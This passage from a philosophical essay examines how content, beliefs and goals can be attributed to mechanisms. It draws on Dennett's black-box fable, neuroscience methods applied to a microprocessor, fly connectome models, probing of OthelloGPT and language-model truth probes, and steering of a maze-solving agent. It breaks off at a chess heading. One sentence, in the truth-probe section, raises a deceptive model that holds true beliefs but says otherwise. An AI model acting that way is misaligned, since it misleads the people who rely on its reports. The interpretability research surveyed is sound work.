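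The comparison with the car establishes that the button causes the flash. It is less clear that the content of the sentence does. Better evidence comes from changing the strings. If someone replaces a true sentence with another true sentence that has quite different bits, the red light still flashes. If she changes one word so that the sentence is false according to box B's database, the green light flashes instead. In other cases, we would usually take such results to show that we had found what makes the difference. A critic can still insist that the electrical states alone cause the flash in each trial, but the same objection applies to the high and low voltages in any ordinary explanation of a circuit, once a physicist describes them in enough detail.

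The most stubborn objectors say that red and green are very complicated syntactic properties, meaning properties of how the bits are arranged, and that the boxes only behave as if their strings had content. Dennett concedes in a postscript that some "godforsaken and utterly inscrutable" syntactic description must exist. But he argues that one would also exist if Bo had been sitting inside box B and working the lights, because Bo's brain also responds to the physical form of a sentence. So anyone who denies that the box's states have content merely because such a description exists must also deny that Bo's states have content. Some characters accept this and conclude that nothing has content.

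Dennett's argument is convincing against that objection, but it doesn't work against someone who distinguishes Bo from the box by their histories. Some characters say that Al and Bo were in a sense in the boxes, since they had built the databases as models of their own beliefs. If so, box B's entry about whales is about whales because Bo meant it to be. The entry really has that content but gets it from Bo, and the evidence for it is the database's origin.

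The content is more than a convenient summary of past trials, because it allows people to predict the effects of strings that nobody has sent, including one that breaks a regularity the scientists had relied on. Yet Dennett adds that he could have told the same story about speech sounds or colours, since it is also very hard to say in physical terms what all "r" sounds or all red things have in common. This makes the fable weaker as an argument about content in particular. It shows that a pattern can be real and useful even if nobody can describe it briefly in physical terms, but a person could accept that and still deny that box B believes anything. The box's entry about whales guides only the choice of a light, and nothing in the story gives the box a goal.

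The fable also doesn't show that content depends on facts outside the boxes. A scientist who thought of trying ASCII could have read the strings without ever meeting Al or Bo. The scientists lacked a good reason to read the strings as English, and they might have found one by guessing and testing the guess on new strings. But only somebody who already knew English could have made that guess, because the record contained all the causal steps without the language needed to make sense of them.

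### Treating a computer chip as a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried something similar with a real machine, applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and in nearly identical form in the Atari video game system. Engineers already understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right account of it.

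Jonas and Kording had a more complete record of the chip than any neuroscientist has of a brain. A group of enthusiasts had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. From this they had built a simulation of the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording used it to run three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games and had no joystick, so each behaviour was only the chip starting a game and drawing its opening images.

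Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after it loses part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by disabling one transistor at a time, forcing it to stay on, and checking whether the chip could still draw the first image of each game. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

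Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude from this, as a neuroscientist might, that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors. The transistors form parts such as adders, which the chip uses to run any program, and a transistor that only one of these games needs may well be necessary for some fourth game. The instructions that make *Donkey Kong* different from *Pitfall* are in the game's program, which the chip reads from memory, so nobody could find them in the processor's wiring.

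The other methods also produced results that looked like findings about a brain. Some transistors switched on more often when the most recent pixel on the screen had a particular brightness, much as some neurones respond to particular sights, but the examples that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The combined activity of neighbouring transistors showed rhythms like those recorded from brains, although in the chip these were a by-product of its calculations. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, even though they are all physically of one type. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined a similar mistake, in which a physiologist finds a spot in a processor that responds to certain numbers and declares it part of a "number representation area". The spot is a circuit that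 handles one bit of a number during arithmetic.

Some results were correct. A method for estimating which parts influence one another showed that the chip's registers, where it keeps the numbers it is working on, affect its accumulator, where it collects results. But the method did not detect the influence in the opposite direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, which revealed signs of the chip's clock and of its switching between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording thought these findings fell well short of an engineering student's knowledge of how transistors make up logic gates, how gates make up adders, and how adders and registers carry out instructions.

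They concluded that more data would not have helped, because they already had all of it, but they thought that better theories might have. Someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could have looked for them, and someone who controlled exactly which instructions it ran could have seen what each part contributed. Their result shows that researchers can have a complete record of a mechanism, and even run it as a working copy, without discovering how the system is organised or what it is for. It doesn't show that such a record is insufficient in principle, since the enthusiasts' wiring diagram was good enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour, and engineers can find the adders in it.

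Many neuroscientists objected that a chip is a poor stand-in for a brain, partly because the two fail differently. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* explains that brains are highly redundant, so other circuits can often take over when one stops working. In an experiment described in Benster's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurones that were active when young zebrafish swam. The fish usually kept swimming, but differently. They even swam more often after losing neurones in one area that researchers thought was important for swimming and posture. A damaged chip, by contrast, tends either to run normally or to crash.

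This is a good reason not to expect the same counts from a brain, but it doesn't make the effects of damage easier to interpret. If another circuit takes over, a part may look unnecessary even though the behaviour normally depends on it. A gradual change in behaviour could be more informative than a crash, but it can also be puzzling, as with the zebrafish that swam more often. Part of the difference may come from the test, since Jonas and Kording recorded only whether an image appeared and would have missed subtler faults. Benster accepts the criticism that brains and chips differ, but agrees with Jonas and Kording that disabling transistors one by one wouldn't reveal how a processor works. He would rather stimulate a few at a time, learn what each small circuit does and work up to larger ones. This requires researchers to know where one circuit ends and the next begins, and nobody knows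 whether brains divide up as neatly as chips do.

### What the wiring of a worm has shown

In 1986, researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurones. The map has helped researchers find groups of neurones that work together. According to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a mathematical analysis of the worm's wiring "rediscovered" several known circuits, but the researchers could recognise those circuits because earlier work had already identified them. Other researchers have used the worm's anatomy to limit the possible models of its whole brain, then fitted the models to recordings of its neurones.

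Biologists have not been able to work out the worm's behaviour from its wiring map alone. A connectome shows which neurones connect, but not everything about how they respond. It also leaves out chemicals that change how a circuit works from one moment to the next, so the same wiring can produce different behaviour. Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that methods for inferring function from anatomy did not go much beyond sorting cells into types. They also doubted that filling in the missing details would be enough, given how little they had learned from the chip's complete wiring.

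### Adding a task to the wiring of a fly

Fruit flies have far more neurones than worms, but researchers know a lot about what some of those neurones do. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combines the wiring of part of the fly's visual system with an assumption about its task. The model has 45,669 neurones of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The connections come from the connectome, and other biological data determine whether each one excites or inhibits the next neurone. Assuming that all neurones of a type are alike reduces the unknown properties to 734 numbers, such as how quickly each type responds and how strong each kind of connection is.

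To find these numbers, they trained the model 50 times to detect motion in clips from an animated film, which produced 50 models with different values. They didn't train on recordings of neural activity, so they could test the models against recordings from 26 earlier studies. Some neurones respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Researchers already knew the preference of 32 cell types, and the typical prediction of the 50 models was right for all of them. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurones detect moving bright edges and T5 neurones detect moving dark ones.

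The assumed task explains only part of this success. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring but gave the unknown properties random values, the models still accurately predicted the preferences for brighter or dimmer light, so those predictions depended little on the task. But the same models poorly predicted which cells detect motion and in which direction, so the wiring wasn't enough for that. The task wasn't enough either, because models that learned to detect motion but were given only the connections between types of cell, not between individual cells, predicted neural activity poorly.

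Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection as the task because decades of experiments had shown that these circuits detect motion, not because they inferred it from the wiring. Al and Bo could likewise explain the strings because they knew that the boxes exchanged sentences. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) comes closer to working from wiring alone. Seung used the connections of six cell types in the same part of the fly's brain to predict that these cells respond to the angle of a line or an edge and help the fly to see shapes. Seung made this testable prediction without a trained model, but already knew that the circuit's input came from the eyes. Without that fact, it would be hard to tell that the connections had anything to do with shapes.

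Other experiments suggest that wiring doesn't determine a network's task if researchers can adjust the strengths of the connections. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, took the wiring of a male fly's central nervous system, with 166,700 neurones and about 25.6 million connections, and used training to set the strength of each connection. One version learned to add whole numbers with sums up to 100 and got 92.77% of new problems right. Another learned to match simple English sentences to simulated touches on the fly's legs. Flies do neither of these things. The wiring still made some tasks easier to learn. Networks with the same number of connections at each neurone but otherwise scrambled wiring got only 67.93% of the sums right.

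Cho and colleagues could adjust millions of connection strengths, compared with the 734 unknown numbers in the motion model, so their result doesn't mean that a living fly's brain could just as well be doing arithmetic. A real fly's connections have particular strengths, which limit what its brain can do. To test how much such limits help, Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reconstruct the networks' activity from their wiring and task. The correlation between real and reconstructed activity was 0.85 when each neurone had only 10% of the possible connections, but 0.38 when it had 80%. When they also had rough measurements of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however many connections there were.

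### When the wiring and the task still leave a choice

Even with the right wiring and the right task, training can produce a model that works differently from the fly. T4c, a type of T4 neurone, responds to upward motion in real flies. Lappalainen and colleagues found three groups among their 50 models: in one T4c preferred upward motion, in another it preferred downward motion, and in the third it had no preference. Their average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The group that matched real flies did best, but its error was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group that preferred downward motion. A researcher who knew only the wiring, the task and these scores would have had little reason to be confident about what activity in T4c indicated.

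Later work makes the scores look even less reliable as a guide. *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling* (2026) reports that when researchers retrained such models under nominally identical conditions, the models performed the task about equally well each time, but the group with the lowest error didn't reliably match the recordings from real flies. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) checked the preferred directions of eight kinds of T4 and T5 neurones in the 50 original models. Only 190 of the 400 directions were within 45 degrees of the fly's. Random directions would have given about 100, so the models had captured something real about the fly, but more than half of their directions were wrong.

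Dhawan also trained ordinary image-processing networks, with no fly wiring, on the same task. The two kinds of network responded in similar ways to one motion illusion. Neither kind reproduced the response of real flies to a stationary pattern of gradual changes in brightness, which makes them turn. Dhawan had predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly models would show this response, but only three did for one version of the pattern and another three for the other. The comparison shows that similar behaviour on a task is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, but it can't isolate the effect of the wiring because the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

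A common way to argue that a brain's wiring matters is to scramble it in a model and see whether the model performs worse. In *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, Liu (2026) found that the result can depend on properties of neurones that nobody has measured. Liu tested a model of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain where it learns to associate smells with reward or punishment. When Liu tuned the unknown properties separately for each wiring, one part of the real wiring gave an accuracy 0.09 higher than a scrambled version. When Liu allowed only values consistent with independent measurements of real flies, the real wiring gave an accuracy 0.09 lower. Images of fly brains suggest that one type of cell makes up about 44% of those active in response to a smell, and with that value the model with real wiring couldn't learn at all. Since real flies learn smells, something must be missing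 from the model.

Other conclusions in Liu's study held up under every method of comparison. Keeping the signals for reward and punishment separate helped the model learn, and a circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing needed its actual layout to retain a direction. Researchers can therefore learn something about function from wiring, but they needed to know that one circuit learns about smells and another tracks direction before they could ask whether each circuit's wiring suited its task.

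A few measurements of neurones can resolve much of what the wiring leaves uncertain. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied pairs of artificial networks with the same connections but different neurone properties. Training one network to copy the other's output often failed to reproduce the other's internal activity, but recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurones could resolve the difference. Lappalainen and colleagues found the same in their fly models. When they selected the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, as it does in real flies, those models also had the correct light preferences for two other cell types. They based this selection on experiments in which researchers showed flies moving edges and recorded which neurones responded.

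## Correlations between inner states and states of the world

Neuroscientists can often tell from a person's brain activity what she is looking at, if they have enough records that pair sights with neural responses, like those from the fly experiments. AI researchers can similarly tell from a network's activations which facts its input describes. But both groups need to know the facts first to find these correlations, and an inner state can vary with a fact without representing it.

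### How decoding and probes work

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) explain brain decoding with an example experiment in *Decoding the Brain*. People look at stripes that tilt one way or the other while a scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers pick a region, such as V1, the first part of the cortex to process what the eyes see. If the region has N voxels, each viewing gives N numbers, which the researchers treat as a point in N-dimensional space. A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary that separates the points for one tilt from the points for the other. The researchers fit the boundary to some of the viewings and test it on the rest. If it distinguishes the tilts better than chance, the activity contains information about the tilt.

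A probe does the same for an artificial network, using a small classifier trained to predict a fact about the world from the network's inner states. Harding describes the usual procedure in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Researchers run a language model on many sentences, record its activations at some layer, and pair each record with a correct label, such as whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations alone and test it on new sentences.

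Harding uses a result from information theory to say what a successful probe establishes. Let H(Z) be the uncertainty about the label Z before anyone looks at the activations h, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The information that the activations carry about the label is the difference:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h).

A probe's average loss measures how badly it predicts the labels. In the long run, this loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so the information the activations carry about Z is at least H(Z) minus the loss. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is one bit, and if a probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number.

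In both methods the labels come from outside the mechanism. The experimenter supplies them from her own record of the world, because the scan doesn't show which stripes were on the screen and nothing in a network's activations is marked "singular". The classifier can't be trained without them. Once she has trained a probe, she can use it on cases she hasn't labelled, but she trusts it because it worked on cases she had labelled.

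### Why carrying information is not enough

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) compares probes with this kind of relation, which philosophers have long used to explain representation. One difficulty is that beliefs can be false. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so if representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, no representation could be false. Another difficulty is that a state can carry information that the system never uses.

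AI researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation. Harding proposes reserving the word for activations that meet three conditions: they carry information about a property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent the property. A successful probe shows only that the activations carry the information.

To test whether a model uses information about a property, Harding would change the activations so that probes could no longer detect the property, leave everything else as it was, and see whether the output got worse in the expected way. Suppose a model that has read "the man with the children" gives "is" a 99% chance of being the next word and "are" a 1% chance. If removing the information about number makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using it. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change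 has probably disturbed something else. Such disturbances are hard to avoid because the same activations can carry information about several properties. Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent when researchers can't change one without changing the other.

Harding's test for misrepresentation checks whether correcting a model's inner state also corrects its mistake. Suppose a language model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If she is right, changing the activations so that they mark the word as a noun should make the model accept the sentence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this condition, on the grounds that misrepresentation alone doesn't explain a system's failures. The test still seems useful as evidence, because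 if correcting a state removes the mistake, it is hard to maintain that the state merely correlated with the property it was thought to represent.

Neuroscientists have often inferred that a brain region represents something just because they can decode it from the region's activity. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false, because a scientist's classifier may rely on information that the brain doesn't use. Their main example is V1. Other evidence shows that it represents the tilt of lines, in columns of cells on a scale of about 2 mm. fMRI voxels are usually larger than that, so each one should blur the columns together. Scientists can decode the tilt anyway, and they disagree about why. The classifier may be exploiting slight unevenness in how voxels sample the columns, a bias in V1's map of the visual field, or activity caused by the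 edges of the striped pattern. So even when a region does represent what scientists decode from it, the classifier may be relying on something other than that representation.

Both high and low decoding accuracy can mislead about what a brain area represents. Seymour and colleagues decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from MT+, although MT+ is the area that specialises in motion. Dubois and colleagues couldn't decode a face's identity from scans of certain areas of macaques' brains, although recordings from single neurones show that those areas represent it strongly. Neuroscientists prefer linear classifiers because a single neurone could plausibly do the same calculation, which makes it more likely that the brain could use the decoded information. But using only linear classifiers doesn't help much, because they are good at finding any combination of voxels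 that separates two conditions, whether or not the brain combines them. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary representation of numbers from features of their decimal form. This worked because binary and decimal numbers correspond systematically, so successful decoding doesn't reveal which scheme a system uses.

Behaviour can help show which decodable information the brain uses. Williams and colleagues could decode a shape's category from both early visual areas and a later area, but the later area was the only one where decoding depended on whether the person had answered correctly. Ritchie and colleagues consider this better evidence but still not enough, because activity in one area may correlate with information that the brain actually reads from another. They prefer to start from a psychological model of how people make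 a judgement and test whether brain activity fits its detailed predictions. For example, Carlson, Ritchie and others found that people categorised objects faster when their brain activity was further from the classifier's boundary between categories, as one would expect if the distance measured how clear the evidence was.

### The network that learned Othello

The best-known probing experiment on an artificial network used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. A list of moves therefore shows where the discs are, but you have to follow the whole game to know their colours. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on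 such lists. It learned to predict the next move without being given the rules, a picture of the board or any reward for winning.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games. The first version's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network was just memorising games, they trained it again without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its top-ranked move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

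They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than the 27% or so for linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which are more flexible, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* warns that a probe might learn to do the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. But the untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, and nonlinear probes on them were still wrong about 26% of the time, so most of the computation needed to follow the game must have come from training the network.

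In the most important experiment, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output indicated that one disc had changed colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. Predictions made without the adjustment averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the same altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have learned the right moves for it from examples. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the adjustment.

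These interventions are good evidence that the network used the information, as Harding requires. They also come close to showing misrepresentation, since the network chose moves as if a disc were black when it was white in the actual game. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the finding to discovering two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your own game of Othello. The interventions are like moving a seed and seeing the next move change accordingly.

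Li and colleagues also altered one tile at a time to see which tiles affected each prediction. In the version trained on random games, these were almost always the tiles that made the move legal. In the championship version, many other tiles also mattered, as they do to expert players. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced Othello player could guess from these patterns what the first version was trying to do. This evidence of a goal would come partly from inside the network, but only someone who already knew the game could interpret it.

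### A better description of the board

The linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same trained network but labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. This raised a linear probe's accuracy from about 75% to as much as 99.6%. They could also change the network's representation of the board more simply, by adding a fixed direction to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 mistakes. A probe may therefore score poorly only because the researchers described the world in unhelpful terms.

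The network could be described as representing discs as "mine" and "yours" or as black and white. On any single turn the two descriptions pick out the same discs, so altering the board on that turn can't decide between them. "Mine" and "yours" is the simpler description because the same direction works on every turn, whereas a direction that meant "black" would have to reverse after each move. That simplicity is a good reason to prefer it, but both descriptions carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is.

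According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), several studies support a two-step account in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. A simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves. Altering the board representation still changed the late moves as expected, with only 0.112 mistakes on average, which suggests that the network used both the board and some shortcuts.

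The result holds for more than one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, which doesn't learn from labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features of the board. Calculating that accuracy still required knowing the real boards.

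### Whether the network has a model of the game

Many researchers concluded that the network had learned a "world model", but they meant different things by the term. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a network has a world model if a simple function, called a probe, can read some simplified state of the world from its activations. It adds that the network has learned this model only if no equally simple function could read the same state directly from the input.

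Statistics about which words appear together roughly encode, in linear form, gender and which cities are the capitals of which countries, so a probe that finds such facts in a language model may be finding something that was already in the data. In Othello, the list of moves makes it easy to tell which tiles are empty but not what colour the others are, so the probes' success with colours is much better evidence that the network computed something.

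Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't count perfect performance as evidence of a model, because a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking it up in a table. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) think that probes are also insufficient, and propose testing what the network learns next. Researchers may find many different states in the same activations, and can't tell from a probe alone which one the network uses. If it uses the state of the board, it should learn new facts about boards easily.

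In their test for Othello, Vafa and colleagues give every board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network on a few lists of moves with the labels of the boards they lead to, see how it labels other lists, and repeat this with many sets of random labels. For two lists x and x′, and the retrained network m, they measure

R = P(m(x) = m(x′) | same board)

D = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | different boards).

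R is high if the network gives the same label to different lists that lead to the same board. D is high if it often gives different labels to lists that lead to different boards. Both measures are needed, because a network that labelled everything 0 would have a perfect R and a D of zero.

By this test, the networks had only a weak tendency to generalise according to the state of the board. They tended instead to go by which moves were legal next. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in a network that accurately predicted the paths of planets. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which varied with the sample of data.

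These results are compatible with the earlier interventions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that the network's representation of the board affects the moves it predicts, while Vafa and colleagues found that the network mostly doesn't rely on the board when it learns something new. The original task rewarded only legal moves, so training didn't push the network to distinguish between boards that allowed the same moves. But the difference between the two findings matters for attributing beliefs, because a person who believes that a disc is black can use that belief to choose a move, count the score or describe the board. The network has a state that tracks the disc and guides its moves, which is some of what we expect of a belief, but there is much less evidence that it can use the state for anything else.

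### Looking for beliefs in language models

A language model might represent a sentence without accepting it, so researchers have looked for a state that marks sentences as true. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an earlier study in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested these probes. The original statements had included "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy fell this far even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

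The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Adding negations exposes this mistake, but others are harder to rule out. Researchers need uncontroversial facts to train a probe, and these are usually also easy to check online, accepted by scientists and believed by most people in the West. A probe could be detecting any of these properties instead of truth. Researchers also can't train a probe on the disputed questions where they would most like to know what a model believes, such as whether taking multivitamins does any good.

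Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using truth labels by searching for a state that marks a statement's negation as false whenever it marks the statement as true. This requires researchers to know which sentences contradict each other, but not which are true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method also failed when they rephrased sentences with negations. They argued that too many properties other than truth meet this consistency requirement, including being true in some imaginary world.

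In response to these failures, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling a state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree.

Accuracy means the state should usually be right about things the model ought to know. This resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which is closer to Lewis's version. They rejected this because it is hard to say which falsehoods a system should believe after training on much of the internet.

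Coherence means that the state should be logically consistent and stay the same when a claim is rephrased. A model that strongly believes Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that it isn't, and it should give the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" as on "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent system won't confidently accept both that it does and that it doesn't.

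Uniformity means that the same method of reading the state should work for every subject, from geography to arithmetic. This would justify using a probe on questions whose answers researchers don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein report some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true from false sometimes differed even between closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities.

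Use requires the state to guide what the model writes, as a belief would. A probe can pick out a state that the model doesn't use, as Sutter and colleagues' linear map apparently did with the carried one in addition. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends the newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief. In a real test of this kind, Marks and Tegmark altered a candidate state for truth and checked whether a model became worse at saying which statements were true. Such tests are harder to interpret than the ones with Othello, because we know which moves are legal on an altered board but don't generally know what a model would do with an altered belief. An honest model and a deceptive one would both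 do better with true beliefs, but they would say different things. As with Dennett's mouse, an observer has to assume something about the system's goals to infer its beliefs from its behaviour.

Accuracy, coherence and use describe what a belief does, but Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they included uniformity partly for researchers' benefit. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single state would represent them, and no single probe could read them. Failing the uniformity standard is therefore better evidence that an attribution will be hard to justify than that it is false. Herrmann and Levinstein also chose to look inside models partly because the language models of 2024 offered so little behaviour to use as evidence. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents.

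### Trying to read a goal from the weights

To train a probe for goals, researchers need systems whose goals they think they know, usually because they trained those systems themselves. The labels therefore rest on outside evidence about each system's history, whereas the labels for an Othello board probe come from a record of the game.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, tried this with very simple systems. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, and the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then used linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict, from a network's raw weights, which task it had learned. With enough networks for a reliable result, neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

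They conclude that a network does not directly encode goals, and that so many different sets of weights can serve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. They acknowledge that the kind of classifier they used may have caused the failure, but they think this unlikely because linear and nonlinear classifiers both failed.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that researchers should not expect to recognise a goal from weights alone. It gives little evidence about whether they could find one in the activity of a system that plans. The classifier had access only to the weights and not to what the networks did with an input, whereas the Othello probes read activations while the network was following a game. Someone who ran each network on points from both tasks could probably tell many of them apart by checking which points they separated correctly, unless the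 same boundary happened to work for both. These networks also had goals only in a minimal sense, since they sorted points and could not pursue an outcome by different means when circumstances changed.

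## Experiments that change inner states and watch the result

Researchers can look for a goal or a plan more directly by changing a network's activity while it is working. Suppose they think a certain state is a robot's plan to leave by the back door. If they're right, changing it into a plan to leave by the front door should send the robot to the front door, by whatever route the furniture allows. Making the robot stop or wander isn't enough, because damage to many other parts would have the same effect.

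The experiments use two techniques. In patching, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy part of its activity from the second run into the first, and let the first run continue. The replacement tests of causal abstraction work this way. In steering, researchers add a chosen pattern of activity. If h is the network's activity at some point, the steered activity is

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the pattern and α sets its strength. Researchers often obtain v by subtracting the network's average activity in one kind of case from its average activity in another.

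Both techniques can put a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour in that state may reveal little about how it normally works. Good experiments therefore include a comparison, such as adding a random pattern of the same size, or copying activity from a run in which the supposed goal or plan is the same.

### Moving the cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that guides an agent through mazes that contain cheese. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and either moves the agent up, down, left or right or keeps it still. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in new mazes the agent sometimes goes to that corner instead of the cheese.

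About halfway through the network, its activity is divided into 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids and found 11 channels in which high numbers marked the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked the network's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the move mainly by carrying the position of the cheese, although they must have carried something else too.

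Next, they set a single number in one of these 11 channels to a high value. All 128 channels together hold 32,768 numbers. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This counts against the channels merely correlating with the agent's route. It also counts against a lookup table or learned reflex that links each picture to a move, because the route changed while the picture stayed the same. But the network may not plan a route in advance. It could have learned to move, one step at a time, towards whatever these channels mark.

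The edits also gave only partial control of the agent. On small mazes, editing one channel gave the agent an average probability of 0.647 for each step towards the chosen square, and editing all 11 channels raised this only to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Mini and colleagues call these channels representations of a goal, but they may be closer to a belief about where the cheese is. If Dennett's mouse is misled about where the cheese is, it will run to the wrong hole even though its desire hasn't changed. Another of Mini and colleagues' experiments fits this reading. They took the difference between the network's activity in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent less likely to head for the cheese, often as if the network couldn't see any, but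 adding it didn't make the agent more likely to do so. Adding it ought to have had some effect if it strengthened a desire for cheese, but might well have had none if it only repeated the signal that the cheese is in that place. The evidence that the agent has the goal is that it goes to the place the channels mark.

Even saying that the agent "went to the cheese" depends on facts about the maze. The network turns a picture into a choice between five outputs, which amount to going somewhere only because the game moves the agent in response. To predict where an edit would send the agent, Mini and colleagues had to match positions in the channel to positions in the game. If the same network were connected to a game that used the same picture of cheese for a trap, the edit would have the same effect on the network's outputs, but we would say that the agent had headed for a trap. As with the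 gate on the robot arm, we can't tell from a record of the network alone which description is right.

### Looking ahead in chess

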